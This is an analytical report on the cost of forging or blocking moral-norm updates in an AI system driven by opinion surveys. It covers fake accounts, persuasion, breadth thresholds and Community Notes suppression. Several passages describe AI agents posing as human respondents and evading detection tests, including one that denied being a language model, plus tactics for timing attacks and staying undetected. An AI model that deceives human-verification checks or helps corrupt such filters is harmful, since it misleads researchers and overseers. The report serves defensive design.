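Fake participants cost much more when verification requires more than a phone. *SoK* (2023), a review of ways to verify people online, puts a fake identity document at about $200. It also estimates that an operation with 6,200 fake users, each needing a plausible address, would spend roughly $17 million a month on premises, staff and documents, or about $2,800 per user. The review describes its numbers as rough, and a criminal group that recruited existing households could probably do it for much less.

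The next table collects these prices for the reference filter. The prices come from different years and describe different goods, so their orders of magnitude are more reliable than the exact figures.

| What the filter requires | Price per false supporter | Bill for 210,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A British phone number, once | $0.10 | $21,000 |
| An American phone number, once | $0.26 | $54,600 |
| A Japanese phone number, once | $4.93 | $1.04 million |
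| An established account, at the price for X | $17 | $3.6 million |
| A phone number kept for 24 months at $3 a month | $72 | $15.1 million |
| An identity document | $200 | $42 million |

The invented $10 falls between the cost of passing a phone check and the cost of an established account. It is about 100 times too high for a filter that only sends a text message to a British number, and 20 times too low for one that effectively enforces a document requirement.

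### Answering the survey

An account that never answers doesn't help the forger. In the reference filter, the random sample reaches about 1,615 false supporters a month, and each has to give a believable interview.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that poses as a survey participant for about 5 cents a survey. It gives itself traits such as an age, income and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch inattentive respondents. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

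Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents per poll would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new lead outside the margin of error. At 5 cents each, 52 responses cost $2.60. So few were needed because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of that size is only 16 people. Moving a group's poll result from 35% to 50% would take far more, about 231 fake respondents in a sample of 1,000.

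Even so, at 5 cents each, 1,615 interviews would cost only $81 a month and less than $2,000 over the 24-month window. If the filter paid participants $1.50 a survey, the payment Westwood uses in his calculation, the false supporters would earn the attacker about $56,000 in two years, after subtracting the cost of the interviews. That would cover registering them with American phone numbers, so a designer who pays participants to reduce non-response could end up funding the attack.

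Westwood notes that an attacker must also get accounts onto a panel and have the panel select them. He thinks surveys that sample from postal addresses or random phone numbers are probably immune. *Public opinion trends in American society* says that face-to-face interviews make AI respondents practically impossible in two long-running American surveys, the ANES and the GSS. An attacker could still bribe the people interviewers visit, but would first have to find them.

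### Do fake respondents get through?

Critics think Westwood has shown less than his title suggests. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than lasting in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's devices, behaviour and history. They also object that he withheld his code, though his manuscript says he published the analysis code and held back only the scripts that submit answers to a survey site. One of the critics works for Prolific, a company that sells survey responses, and another used to advise it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply.

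Their main objection is a good one for a persistence window, because a forger would have to keep the same fake people looking real for two years, and Westwood didn't test that.

The best independent measurement so far is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on a range of AI agents and on 211 people they watched take the survey in person. Five tests worked well, including typing rhythm, tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of these five tests, while every commercial agent working alone failed at least one.

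On seven survey platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the other five fell between 8.6% and 19.6%. Some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text. A preprint from Prolific's researchers found less contamination. It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as likely AI, compared with 16% at Mechanical Turk. But Prolific paid for that study, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't check the detection tool because the company hasn't released it.

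Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that would evade detection. All six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey failed. One designer, who knew every test and could practise on them, built an agent that was never caught, although it skipped one of the five tests. Each survey took that agent 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1.

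As Zhang and colleagues suggest, that loss should deter ordinary fraud, because nobody spends $6.23 to earn $1, but a forger who wants to change an AI system's norms isn't trying to make money from the survey. At $6.23 each, the 1,615 monthly interviews would cost about $10,000, or $241,000 over 24 months, which is close to the total based on the invented $5. Keeping the tests secret gives more protection than the running cost does. If the filter changed its tests every month, the attacker would have to find out about each new set in time, and missing one could expose thousands of accounts.

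At the end of the survey, participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. As a result, Mechanical Turk respondents looked far more tolerant of the practice than the verified humans did, and most of the difference disappeared when the researchers excluded the suspicious responses. This difference arose even though nobody had tried to fake a moral shift. Some of those who failed the tests may have been real people who use AI and see nothing wrong with it, in which case excluding them removed a sincere moral view.

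### Paying to keep people persuaded

An attacker can avoid all these checks by changing what real people think. The difficulty is that persuasion wears off. If an effect lasts L months, holding it for a window of W months takes about

W/L

rounds of spending. The estimates of L vary enormously. As far back as 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with the re-election campaign of the governor of Texas to randomise when and where about $2 million of television and radio advertising ran. Their results, published in 2011, showed that the television advertisements had a strong effect on voting intentions, but most of it had gone within about a week.

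The effects of conversations seem to last longer. In a 2016 study, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that talking to a chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the effect showed no sign of fading after two months.

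The closest evidence on moral judgments is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Its 53 participants, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. For four scenarios, each participant then talked with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating. For four others, they talked with one that discussed something else. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five.

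When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The control ratings hardly moved. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

| Source of influence | How long the effect lasts | Rounds to hold it for 24 months | Rounds if the attacker knows each monthly survey date |
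|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to other people's views, as cited by Teng and colleagues | About 3 days | 243 | 24 |
| Television advertising in Texas | About a week | 104 | 24 |
| Chatbot on moral judgments | At least 2 weeks | At most 52 | At most 24 |
| Chatbot on conspiracy theories | At least 2 months | At most 12 | At most 12 |
| Doorstep conversation on prejudice | At least 3 months | At most 8 | At most 8 |

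The last column shows an easily fixed weakness in the reference filter. The filter measures opinion once a month, so an attacker who knows the date needs only a burst of persuasion just before each survey, however quickly the effect fades. Spreading the interviews randomly over the month would make attacking the filter with television advertising about four times as expensive.

Effects don't really vanish all at once, as W/L assumes. If a share r of the persuaded people still hold the new view a month later, an attacker who wants to keep S people persuaded for W monthly readings has to persuade

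S × (1 + (1 − r)(W − 1))

people in total, counting anyone it wins back as a new case. In a very large study of political persuasion by chatbots, which appeared in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. With r at 40%, a 24-month window requires about 15 times as much persuasion as a single reading. This treats a smaller average effect as fewer persuaded people, which is a simplification, and people who have been won over twice may be harder to lose.

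### Minor questions and settled convictions

Teng and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they describe them as a change in core moral values. Giving a relative an undeserved promotion is wrong, but few people's moral outlook depends on that judgment. Even on such questions, average ratings stayed on the same side of the scale. People who thought an act clearly wrong still thought so afterwards, only a little less strongly. A filter based on yes-or-no answers about whether people hold a view would have missed most of the change. Views on punishment mostly didn't shift in a lasting way.

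The sizes of the effects are also uncertain, because the study had 53 participants, and only 26 in the comparison for strictness. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer a second time. The control scenarios began near the middle, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as an explanation for the effects.

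These results may be a fair guide for a question like octopus farming, on which many people have never formed an opinion. They offer little evidence about abortion or capital punishment. People with settled convictions have heard the opposing arguments before and have friends, and sometimes a church or a party, who will argue them back to their original view. A smaller initial effect and a shorter L would each raise the attacker's costs. The doorstep study is some evidence in the other direction, since prejudice is not a trivial attitude and the change lasted for months.

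### How many minds, and at what price

Like taking over an opponent's registration, persuading an opponent halves the number an attacker needs, to 15,000 per group. But the attacker usually can't tell who is registered, so it has to persuade the population from which the participants come. If a group's population is P, the number of people it has to persuade is

P(θ − p)

If each pool represents five million adults, the attacker needs to persuade 750,000 people per group, or 5.25 million across seven groups. That is 25 people persuaded for every false supporter.

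In 2025 Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one American voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. Most of the money goes on recruiting people for the conversation, which is cheap to run. At $48 each, persuading 5.25 million people once would cost $252 million. Repeating it at the rate Hackenburg's figures imply would bring the total to about $3.7 billion. Even that may be too low, because campaigns move opinion by a few points at most, and the last of the 15 points would cost far more than the first.

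Much of the protection depends on keeping the list of participants secret, because persuasion would become much cheaper if the list leaked. The attacker could then concentrate on the 455,000 opponents in seven pools and would need to persuade 105,000 of them, at an initial cost of about $5 million. That would still mean winning over nearly one opponent in four, a rate that no experiment on a settled moral question has come close to.

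### What AI personas add

Fake supporters also need coordination, because someone has to keep their stories consistent. Schroeder and colleagues predict AI swarms that would take over this work, and something similar already exists on a small scale.

According to the University of Cambridge, researchers uncovered a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. They found it largely because the operators carelessly let some accounts post the language model's own refusals, which began with phrases like "as an AI language model". We can infer little from this case about how well a careful network would hide, and nothing about whether this one changed anyone's mind.

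Westwood's experiment is better evidence of how much effort coordination takes. He added one sentence to his agent's instructions, telling it to favour the Republicans or the Democrats, and changed nothing else. The hundreds of personas kept their party membership and background, but the share who would vote Republican in 2028 rose from 38% to 97% under the pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% under the pro-Democratic one. Prompts in Russian, Mandarin or Korean still produced suitable answers in English, so an attacker wouldn't need to write in English.

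The near-unanimity is a weakness, because a bloc in which 97% of people agree, whatever their party, is easy to spot if an auditor can work out who belongs to it. Mixing in some dissent would hide the bloc better but require more false supporters. The harder task is to keep each persona consistent over 24 monthly surveys while its owner replaces the underlying model and the panel company watches for patterns. Rothschild and colleagues call for experiments that test this. Until someone runs them, it is reasonable to assume that faking a single survey takes almost no coordination, and to treat the cost of keeping it up for two years as unknown.

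### What known attackers have spent

Few influence operations leave financial records. The cases below come from something close to a confession, a platform's disclosure, a newspaper investigation and a criminal complaint.

| Attacker | Known spending | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer, a political consultant who sent voters fake calls in Joe Biden's voice in January 2024 | About $500 | His own statement to the press |
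| Archimedes Group, an Israeli firm that ran fake accounts aimed mostly at African countries | About $812,000 on advertising | Facebook, 2019 |
| Stoic, an Israeli firm whose fake accounts addressed American lawmakers | About $2 million | The New York Times, 2024, which reported that an Israeli ministry paid |
| Project Lakhta, the Russian operation that included the Internet Research Agency | More than $35 million budgeted for January 2016 to June 2018 | US criminal complaint, 2018 |

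Kramer's $500 would buy about 1,900 American phone verifications, less than 1% of what the reference filter requires. But it would also buy 10,000 of Westwood's survey responses, so one person could afford to fake responses to an open online poll with no registration. Stoic's budget would cover the phone verifications even at Japanese prices, but not 210,000 established accounts. Project Lakhta's budget would cover the accounts, if that many were for sale, but would fall somewhat short of the cost of 210,000 identity documents.

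These comparisons overstate the attacker's resources in one way, because the budgets also paid for wages, offices and other targets. Project Lakhta, for example, targeted audiences in Russia and Europe as well as the United States. But the comparisons probably understate the threat in another way, because the table contains only exposed operations, and a government that cared enough could spend many times $35 million.

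Patience may also matter more than money. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and until 2022 one unpaid volunteer maintained it. In 2021, an account named Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts with almost no history complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. He did, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a back door that could have given its owner access to a vast number of computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about five weeks later, after noticing that logins were taking half a second longer than they should.

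Nobody knows who was behind the account or what the operation cost. One programmer with a few false personas could have done the visible work. At an assumed $150,000 a year, a full-time programmer would have cost about $375,000 over two and a half years, and the work may well have been part-time. The operation lasted longer than the reference filter's 24-month window, and $375,000 is less than some of these operations spent in a single month.

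The case is a poor model for the number of people involved, since Jia Tan had to win the trust of one maintainer and a forger has to supply 210,000 participants, but it is more useful as a model for detection. The account was hard to catch for over two years because it was doing good work, and its risk of detection rose sharply only when it released the back door. An attacker on a moral filter could likewise register accounts early, answer every survey honestly, and change its answers only when it wanted the window to start. The honest answers would give each account the credible history that panels look for, at a few cents a survey, and leave investigators almost nothing to find.

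## What the requirements cost genuine moral change: delay, refusal and cheap blocking

People whose views have really changed have to wait as long as a forger does. If some groups lag far behind the others, the filter may never accept the change. This strictness also helps anyone who wants to keep the old norm, because blocking an update usually takes far fewer false accounts than faking one.

### How long a real majority waits

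Suppose support in a group rises steadily by v percentage points a year. If every monthly reading in the window must pass, the update comes W after the group crosses the threshold. If the filter averages the readings instead, the wait is about W/2, because the average of a steadily rising line equals its value halfway through the window. Raising θ by x points postpones the crossing by x/v years. At 2 points a year, raising the threshold from 50% to 60% delays the update by five years, as much as adding 60 months to the window when every reading must pass.

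A breadth threshold makes everyone wait for the k-th group. If group g starts at p_g and gains v_g points a year, it crosses after (θ − p_g)/v_g years, and the update arrives at

T = (k-th shortest crossing time) + W

If the seventh group is 12 points behind the first and both gain 2 points a year, the breadth requirement adds six years to the two-year persistence window.

Sampling error adds a further delay, because a group whose support has only just passed 50% will often still poll below it. By this report's own rough calculations, with surveys of 1,000 people and support rising by 2 points a year, a single group's last reading below 50% typically comes about ten months after it crosses. If seven groups cross together and the other three never do, a low reading in any of the seven breaks the run, and the last break typically comes after about 18 months. If all ten cross together, up to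 three can read low at once without breaking the run, and the last break typically comes after about six months. Spare groups therefore help honest majorities as well as forgers.

### Interracial marriage in the United States

The American polling company Gallup has asked since 1958 whether people approve of marriage between Black and white Americans. *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007) reports that approval rose from 4% in 1958 to 20% in 1968 and 48% in 1991. It was still 48% in 1994, then rose to 64% in 1997. *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (Gallup, 2021) puts approval at 94% in 2021, an average gain of 1.4 points a year since 1958.

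The next table applies a 50% threshold and a 24-month window. Because the polls are years apart, the table counts the window from the first poll that meets the threshold and assumes that support did not fall back below it between polls. Some dates are probably a few years late as a result.

| Rule | First recorded pass | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of Black Americans | 1968 | 1970 |
| Majorities in three of four regions | 1991 | 1993 |
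| Majorities in two of three age groups | 1991 | 1993 |
| National majority | 1997 | 1999 |
| Majorities of both Black and white Americans | 1997 | 1999 |
| Majorities in all four regions | 2002 | 2004 |
| Majorities in all three age groups | 2007 | 2009 |

The Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967. An AI system that followed the national majority would have caught up 32 years later. The persistence window would account for only two of those years, because for the other 30 most Americans had not yet changed their minds. A designer concerned about moral delay should therefore worry less about W than about θ and whether majority opinion is the right thing to follow.

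A breadth requirement doesn't always slow the filter down. Three of the four regions reached 50% in 1991, when national approval was still 48%, because the South, at 33%, pulled down the national figure but counted as only one failure. The Midwest was at exactly 50%, so a slightly lower reading there would have broken this run. The delay comes from requiring the last group to pass as well. Requiring four regions instead of three adds as much as 11 years, and requiring three age groups instead of two adds as much as 16.

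### Same-sex marriage

Opinion on same-sex marriage moved faster, and Gallup polled it almost every year. Support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Most Democrats have supported it since 2004 and most independents since 2011, but most Republicans did so only in 2021 and 2022 (Gallup, *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*, 2025).

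| Rule, with a 24-month window | Update |
|---|---|
| National average over the window reaches 50% | By November 2012 |
| Majorities in two of three groups (Democrats, independents, Republicans) | 2013 |
| National support of at least 50% in every poll | May 2014 |
| National support of at least 60% in every poll | May 2018 |
| National support of at least 70% in every poll | May 2023 |
| Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in every poll | Never |

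Support first reached a majority in May 2011, at 53%. A poll that December found 48% in favour and 48% against, which broke the run. A new run could begin only in May 2012, when support was exactly 50%. Without the December poll, the update would have come a year earlier. A poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of around four points, so the dip may have been chance.

Support grew by about 2.75 points a year between May 2012 and May 2016, so by the formula, raising the threshold by ten points should have delayed acceptance by 3.6 years, close to the four years in the table. The 70% rule accepts the change in May 2023, just before support begins to slip. If the filter also dropped a norm after 24 months below the threshold, it would have dropped this one in May 2026, with almost two thirds of Americans still in favour. Setting a lower threshold for dropping a norm than for accepting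 it (hysteresis) would have prevented that.

All these dates depend on how pollsters ask the question. In May 2004, when questions on gay rights came first, 42% of Gallup's respondents supported same-sex marriage. In July, without those questions, 32% did. Small differences in wording and sampling may explain some of the gap, but ten points is about six years of change at the long-run rate. A designer's choice of questionnaire can matter more than whether the window is one year or five.

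### A majority in both parties

A designer might reasonably require majorities in both main American parties for several years, to prevent the AI from taking sides. Support for same-sex marriage would have narrowly failed that test. Among Republicans, it rose from 22% in 2004 (Florida Politics, *How U.S. adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed*) to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2021 (CBS News, 2021). It was still 55% in 2022, but Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High* (2023) put it back at 49%, so the majority did not last even two years.

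Gallup called the 49% statistically similar to its recent readings, so chance may have decided the outcome. The shift would have passed by May 2022 if the test had used an average over the window or an unbroken run of 12 months. But Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that Republican support has since fallen to 37%. The longer window therefore screened out a temporary agreement between the parties, as a persistence requirement is meant to do. It also meant that the filter kept a norm that had lost its national majority about a decade earlier.

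The result depends as much on how the designer defines the groups. In Pew Research Center's *Leaned party*, a 2001 to 2019 series that counts independents with the party they lean towards, Republican support peaks at 47%, so the waiting period under the two-party rule never starts. Pew also splits the same public into four groups in two ways. Pew's *Party and ideology* separates conservative Republicans from moderate and liberal ones, and divides Democrats in a similar way. With these groups, a three-of-four rule would have accepted the change in 2016, because moderate and liberal Republicans passed 50% in 2014. Pew's *Detailed party lean* instead separates party members from leaners. With those groups, a three-of-four rule would not have accepted the change until 2019. A four-of-four rule would not have accepted it in either series.

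### Australia's double majority

Australia has applied a breadth rule to constitutional change for more than a century. A proposal must win a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. The Australian Electoral Commission lists 45 proposals since 1906. Eight passed, and another five won a national majority but failed because they did not win enough states.

| Proposal | National vote in favour | States in favour |
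|---|---|---|
| Federal power over aviation, 1937 | 53.56% | 2 |
| Organised marketing of farm products, 1946 | 50.57% | 3 |
| Federal power over industrial employment, 1946 | 50.30% | 3 |
| Simultaneous elections for both houses, 1977 | 62.22% | 3 |
| Terms of senators, 1984 | 50.64% | 2 |

The state requirement therefore stopped five of the 13 proposals that had a national majority. No proposal has won four states and lost nationally, so in practice the breadth test has always been the harder one. Four of the five defeated proposals had narrow national majorities, as one would expect with a breadth rule. The exception is the 1977 proposal, which both main parties supported, as The Tally Room's *Referendum history* points out. The three states that rejected it, Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania, held about a quarter of the population.

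Lowering k slightly, to half the states, would have let through three of the five. The government proposed this change in 1974, but voters rejected it, with 47.99% in favour nationally and a majority only in New South Wales.

The double majority explains only part of the record, since 32 of the 37 failed proposals also lost the national vote. *Getting to Yes* (Kildea, 2025) compares federal referendums with referendums on state constitutions, which need only a simple majority of the state's voters. Nine of the 12 state proposals passed (75%), compared with 18% of federal proposals. Without the requirement for a majority of states, the federal rate would have risen only to 29%. Kildea attributes much of the remaining gap to what was proposed. State governments mostly put forward uncontentious reforms that both sides supported, while federal proposals affected more interests and drew more scrutiny.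 Only three states have held such votes, and New South Wales accounts for eight of the 12.

Kildea also finds that federal proposals raise fears of irreversible change. Hysteresis in AI norm updates may raise similar fears. If participants know that an adopted norm will be hard to remove, some may refuse to support a change they would have accepted on a trial basis.

The Australian record is limited as evidence in two other ways. Governments know the rule and presumably don't propose changes that they expect to fail in too many states, so the true number of blocked changes is larger than five. Most of the proposals also concerned the powers of government, so they are weak evidence about moral change. The closest to a moral shift was the 1967 vote to let the federal government make laws for Aboriginal people and to count them in the census. It won 90.77% of the vote and every state, and a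 breadth rule doesn't hinder a change when agreement is that broad.

### Who gets a veto

The moral objection to a breadth requirement is that the groups slowest to accept a change are often the ones that profit from the old norm. For example, most Black Americans approved of interracial marriage in 1968, but most white Americans did so only in 1997, so a rule that required both would have let white Americans block the change for almost three decades. If the filter counted fishing regions among its groups, they could likewise delay a norm against farming octopuses, which would have no group to represent them.

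The US constitution gives a harsher example. An amendment needs ratification by three quarters of the states, and in 1860 slavery was legal in 15 of 33. If those 15 had held together, no amendment against slavery could have passed until the Union had 60 states, ten more than it has today. John C. Calhoun, a former vice-president who defended slavery, built a political theory on this kind of veto. Under his "concurrent majority", each major interest in society would have to consent before the government could act.

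Defenders of breadth can reply that narrow majorities also commit wrongs. In 1951, after the High Court struck down its ban on the Communist Party, the Australian government asked voters for the power to make laws about communists. The proposal won three states and 49.44% of the national vote. If another 0.6% of voters had switched to Yes without tipping a fourth state, only the breadth requirement would have stopped a bare majority from acting against an unpopular minority.

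Both arguments are sound. A veto protects whichever norm came first, which is valuable when that norm shields people from mistreatment and harmful when the norm is itself a form of mistreatment. A designer could set a lower k for changes that extend protection and a higher one for changes that remove it, but people disagree about which changes do which, most obviously on abortion. Keeping k well below G is a cruder remedy, but it at least prevents any single interest from vetoing a change.

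### Putting a value on delay

Whether an extra month of waiting is worth it depends on how often apparent shifts are genuine and how much harm each kind of error does. Let π be the share of apparent shifts that are genuine, L the harm per month of acting on an outdated norm, and F the harm per month of acting on a forged one. Let Δ be the amount by which the extra month reduces a forger's chance of success, and R the number of months before someone corrects a forged norm. The extra month is worth it if

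(1 − π) × Δ × F × R > π × L

For example, if a forger gets only one attempt and has a 5% chance of being detected each month, extending the window from 24 to 25 months lowers the chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points. If a forged norm would last 24 months, and each month of it does as much harm as a month's delay to a genuine one, the extra month is worthwhile only if fewer than about 26% of apparent shifts are genuine. If the forged norm does ten times as much harm per month, that threshold rises to about 78%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for an AI system, so the formula is more useful for showing what a designer must assume than for choosing a window.

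It also treats the harm of delay as constant, which may be too optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warned that advanced AI could cause *value lock-in*, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations can hardly change it. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism in 2025. Language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from text that those users have written. The researchers found that the diversity of ideas in real ChatGPT conversations dropped after new versions came out. That fits their hypothesis, though changes in who was using ChatGPT might also explain it.

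If they are right, the filter can slow down the change that it is waiting for. Suppose an AI that still holds the old norm reduces the growth in support by a fraction λ. A group then crosses the threshold after

(θ − p)/(v(1 − λ)) years

A group at 40% that would gain 2 points a year without the AI's influence takes five years to reach 50%. If the AI slows that growth by a quarter, it takes almost seven years, and if the AI cancels the growth, the group never reaches 50%. This extension is new and untested, but it implies that a strict filter could hold back genuine moral change more as more people talk to the system.

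Earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, *ProgressGym* (2024), suggests that a system could reduce the delay by predicting moral change. It uses texts from nine centuries and language models trained on them to test whether AI systems can follow changing values, predict where they will go next, and manage the influence that humans and AI have on each other. The reference filter attempts only the first of these tasks, and deliberately does it late.

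Forecasts can be wrong, though. Republican support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.8 points a year from 2004 to 2022. Extending that trend to 2026 would have predicted 62%, but the actual figure was 37%. Relying on forecasts also makes forgery easier. Suppose the filter accepts a change once the trend points to a majority within three years. A forger who raises a group's reading from 35% to 41% over two years creates a trend that would reach 50% three years later. Reaching 41% takes about 10,200 false supporters, a third of the number needed to fake a majority.

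### The price of blocking

A blocker adds false opponents to groups that have genuinely changed their minds. If a group has N participants, of whom pN hold the new view, then adding B false opponents reduces measured support to pN/(N + B). Support is down to the threshold when

B = N(p − θ)/θ

An update must pass in k of the G groups, so a blocker only has to make it fail in G − k + 1 of them. With true support of 60% in every group, blocking an update under the reference filter takes 20,000 false opponents in each of four groups, or 80,000 in all. Forging an update at 35% support takes 210,000 false supporters.

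| Breadth threshold | False supporters to forge at 35% support | False opponents to block at 60% support |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 150,000 | 120,000 |
| 7 of 10 | 210,000 | 80,000 |
| 9 of 10 | 270,000 | 40,000 |
| 10 of 10 | 300,000 | 20,000 |

Each extra group the designer requires makes a shift harder to forge and easier to block. Part of the difference in the table arises because the 60% example is closer to the threshold than the 35% example. But even at 65% support, which is as far from the threshold as 35%, blocking a seven-group rule would take only 120,000 accounts.

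Real groups make blocking easier. Every group that sincerely rejects the new view is one fewer to attack, so if three of the ten already do, the blocker needs only one more. Small groups also take fewer accounts to swing. In the earlier example of ten unequal groups, the four smallest contain 11% of the participants, and if support were 60% in every group, a blocker could hold them back with 22,000 accounts.

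A blocker who adds B false opponents to a group raises the genuine support it needs to pass from θ to θ(1 + B/N), which delays its approval by θB/(Nv) years. If support is rising by 2 points a year, 20,000 false accounts in each of four groups delay the change by five years. All 80,000 accounts would cost about $21,000 at the Cambridge index's price for an American phone verification.

Timing favours the blocker even more. When every month must pass, a forger has to succeed 24 times in a row, but a blocker only once every 24 months. In the month the blocker acts, the filter's sample would include about 667 of the blocker's accounts. Even at $6.23 an interview, the cost of the one survey agent that no detection test caught, those interviews would cost about $4,200, compared with $241,000 for the forger's two years of interviews.

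Sampling error also helps the blocker. With exactly 20,000 false opponents in each of four groups, each group has an even chance of failing in any month, and all four fail together about one month in 16. A blocker who does this for 24 months has a 79% chance of breaking the run at least once. A blocker who acts in only one month can raise the chance to about 90% by adding 8,000 accounts per group.

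A blocker may not need false accounts. If 60% of a group supports a change, its measured support drops to 50% when a third of those supporters fail to answer the survey that month. Spreading a rumour among supporters in four groups that the survey is a scam might be enough to block the change.

Some protections against forgery make blocking easier. If each of seven groups has to complete its own unbroken 24 months, the blocker can break four groups' runs one at a time instead of making all four fail in the same month. Averaging support over the 24 months makes blocking harder. If support is 60%, even a month with a reading of zero lowers the average only to 57.5%, so the blocker has to keep its accounts active for most of the window.

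### Suppression in Community Notes

The most relevant experiment on blocking is a simulation of Community Notes, X's bridging system. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, researchers at Indiana University created 20,000 artificial notes and 10,750 artificial raters. They gave each note a true level of helpfulness and a political slant, and each rater a slant and a degree of generosity. They then generated about 1.8 million ratings, spread across notes and raters as unevenly as in X's real data, and ran X's published code on them. Because they had set the true values, they could count how many helpful notes the algorithm refused.

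The study tested two kinds of bad rater. Indiscriminate raters, acting without coordination, marked down any note that deserved publication. When they made up about 12% of raters and did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Coordinated raters marked down only helpful notes with a particular slant. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every such note and barely affected the rest. If the honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, coordinated groups making up 5% to 19% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of their targets.

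X's code has a safeguard that removes people whose ratings often disagree with the final decision. It caught most indiscriminate bad raters while they were few. Once they made up more than about 12% of raters, they had shifted the consensus so far that their ratings no longer looked unusual. When bad raters coordinated, most of the people the safeguard removed were honest.

Even with only honest raters, the algorithm also rejected 30% to 40% of helpful notes in the easiest realistic setting, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in generosity. The cause seems to be thin and uneven data, because it rejected only 1.3% in a smaller test where everyone rated every note. An opinion filter based on a large random sample of people answering the same question should be closer to the smaller test. One that infers moral agreement from scattered online reactions would probably reject real change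 often, even if nobody was trying to block it.

In the reference filter, the blocker's 80,000 accounts make up about 7% of the enlarged pool and 17% of each attacked group. The shares in the simulations are in the same range, but the two systems work differently, so it would be unwise to make much of the match. The simulated raters also have only one political dimension each, and the bad ones know exactly which notes are helpful, which real saboteurs would not. On the other hand, the researchers built the simulations on the algorithm's own assumptions, which should have made its task easier. Real disagreement has more dimensions and could make the algorithm less accurate.

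In the simulations, coordinated suppression cut the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published from about 20% to 1%, a change that could be noticed by an auditor who knew the notes' slant. A one-month attack on the reference filter would be at least as visible, since support in four groups would fall by ten points and recover the following month. But detecting the attack helps little if the rule still restarts the persistence period. The filter would need a procedure for discarding a corrupted month and continuing the earlier run, and whoever controlled that procedure could use it to rescue a faked shift.

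## Which settings buy robustness most cheaply, and where the returns vanish

### The combined bill

The separate results fit into one formula. If a is what a false supporter costs once and b what it costs each month, the forger's bill is

k × M(θ) × (a + bW) + coordination

where M(θ) = N(θ − p)/(1 − θ) is the number of false supporters needed in each group. The formula is new, assumes equal groups, and leaves out discovery for the moment. For the reference filter k × M is 210,000. With a at $0.10, the price of a British phone verification, and b at $3, the price of keeping a prepaid number, the accounts cost $15.1 million. If they need no upkeep they cost $21,000, however long the window is.

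| What the filter demands | 24-month window | 48-month window |
|---|---|---|
| A British number once, with free answers | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| An American number once, and surveys that a 5-cent AI agent can pass | $56,500 | $58,500 |
| An American number once, and surveys that only the $6.23 agent can pass | $296,000 | $538,000 |
| A British number that stays active throughout | $15.1 million | $30.3 million |
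| An identity document once, and the harder surveys | $42.2 million | $42.5 million |
| An identity document once, and the harder survey for every participant every month | $73.4 million | $104.8 million |

The most expensive 24-month bill is about 3,500 times the cheapest, even though θ, k and W are the same in both. No plausible change to those three settings would affect the bill that much.

Coordination costs matter most in the cheap rows. Maleki and colleagues suggest that the overhead of running a mining pool grows roughly with the number of participants plus the number of periods, rather than with their product. One operator on an assumed $150,000 a year would add $300,000 to a two-year campaign, raising its cost from $21,000 to $321,000. Doubling the window would nearly double that total, because the attacker has to pay the operator for longer. A long window therefore raises the attacker's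 costs somewhat even when accounts are free, though the increase may be negligible for an attacker with volunteers or a salaried intelligence service.

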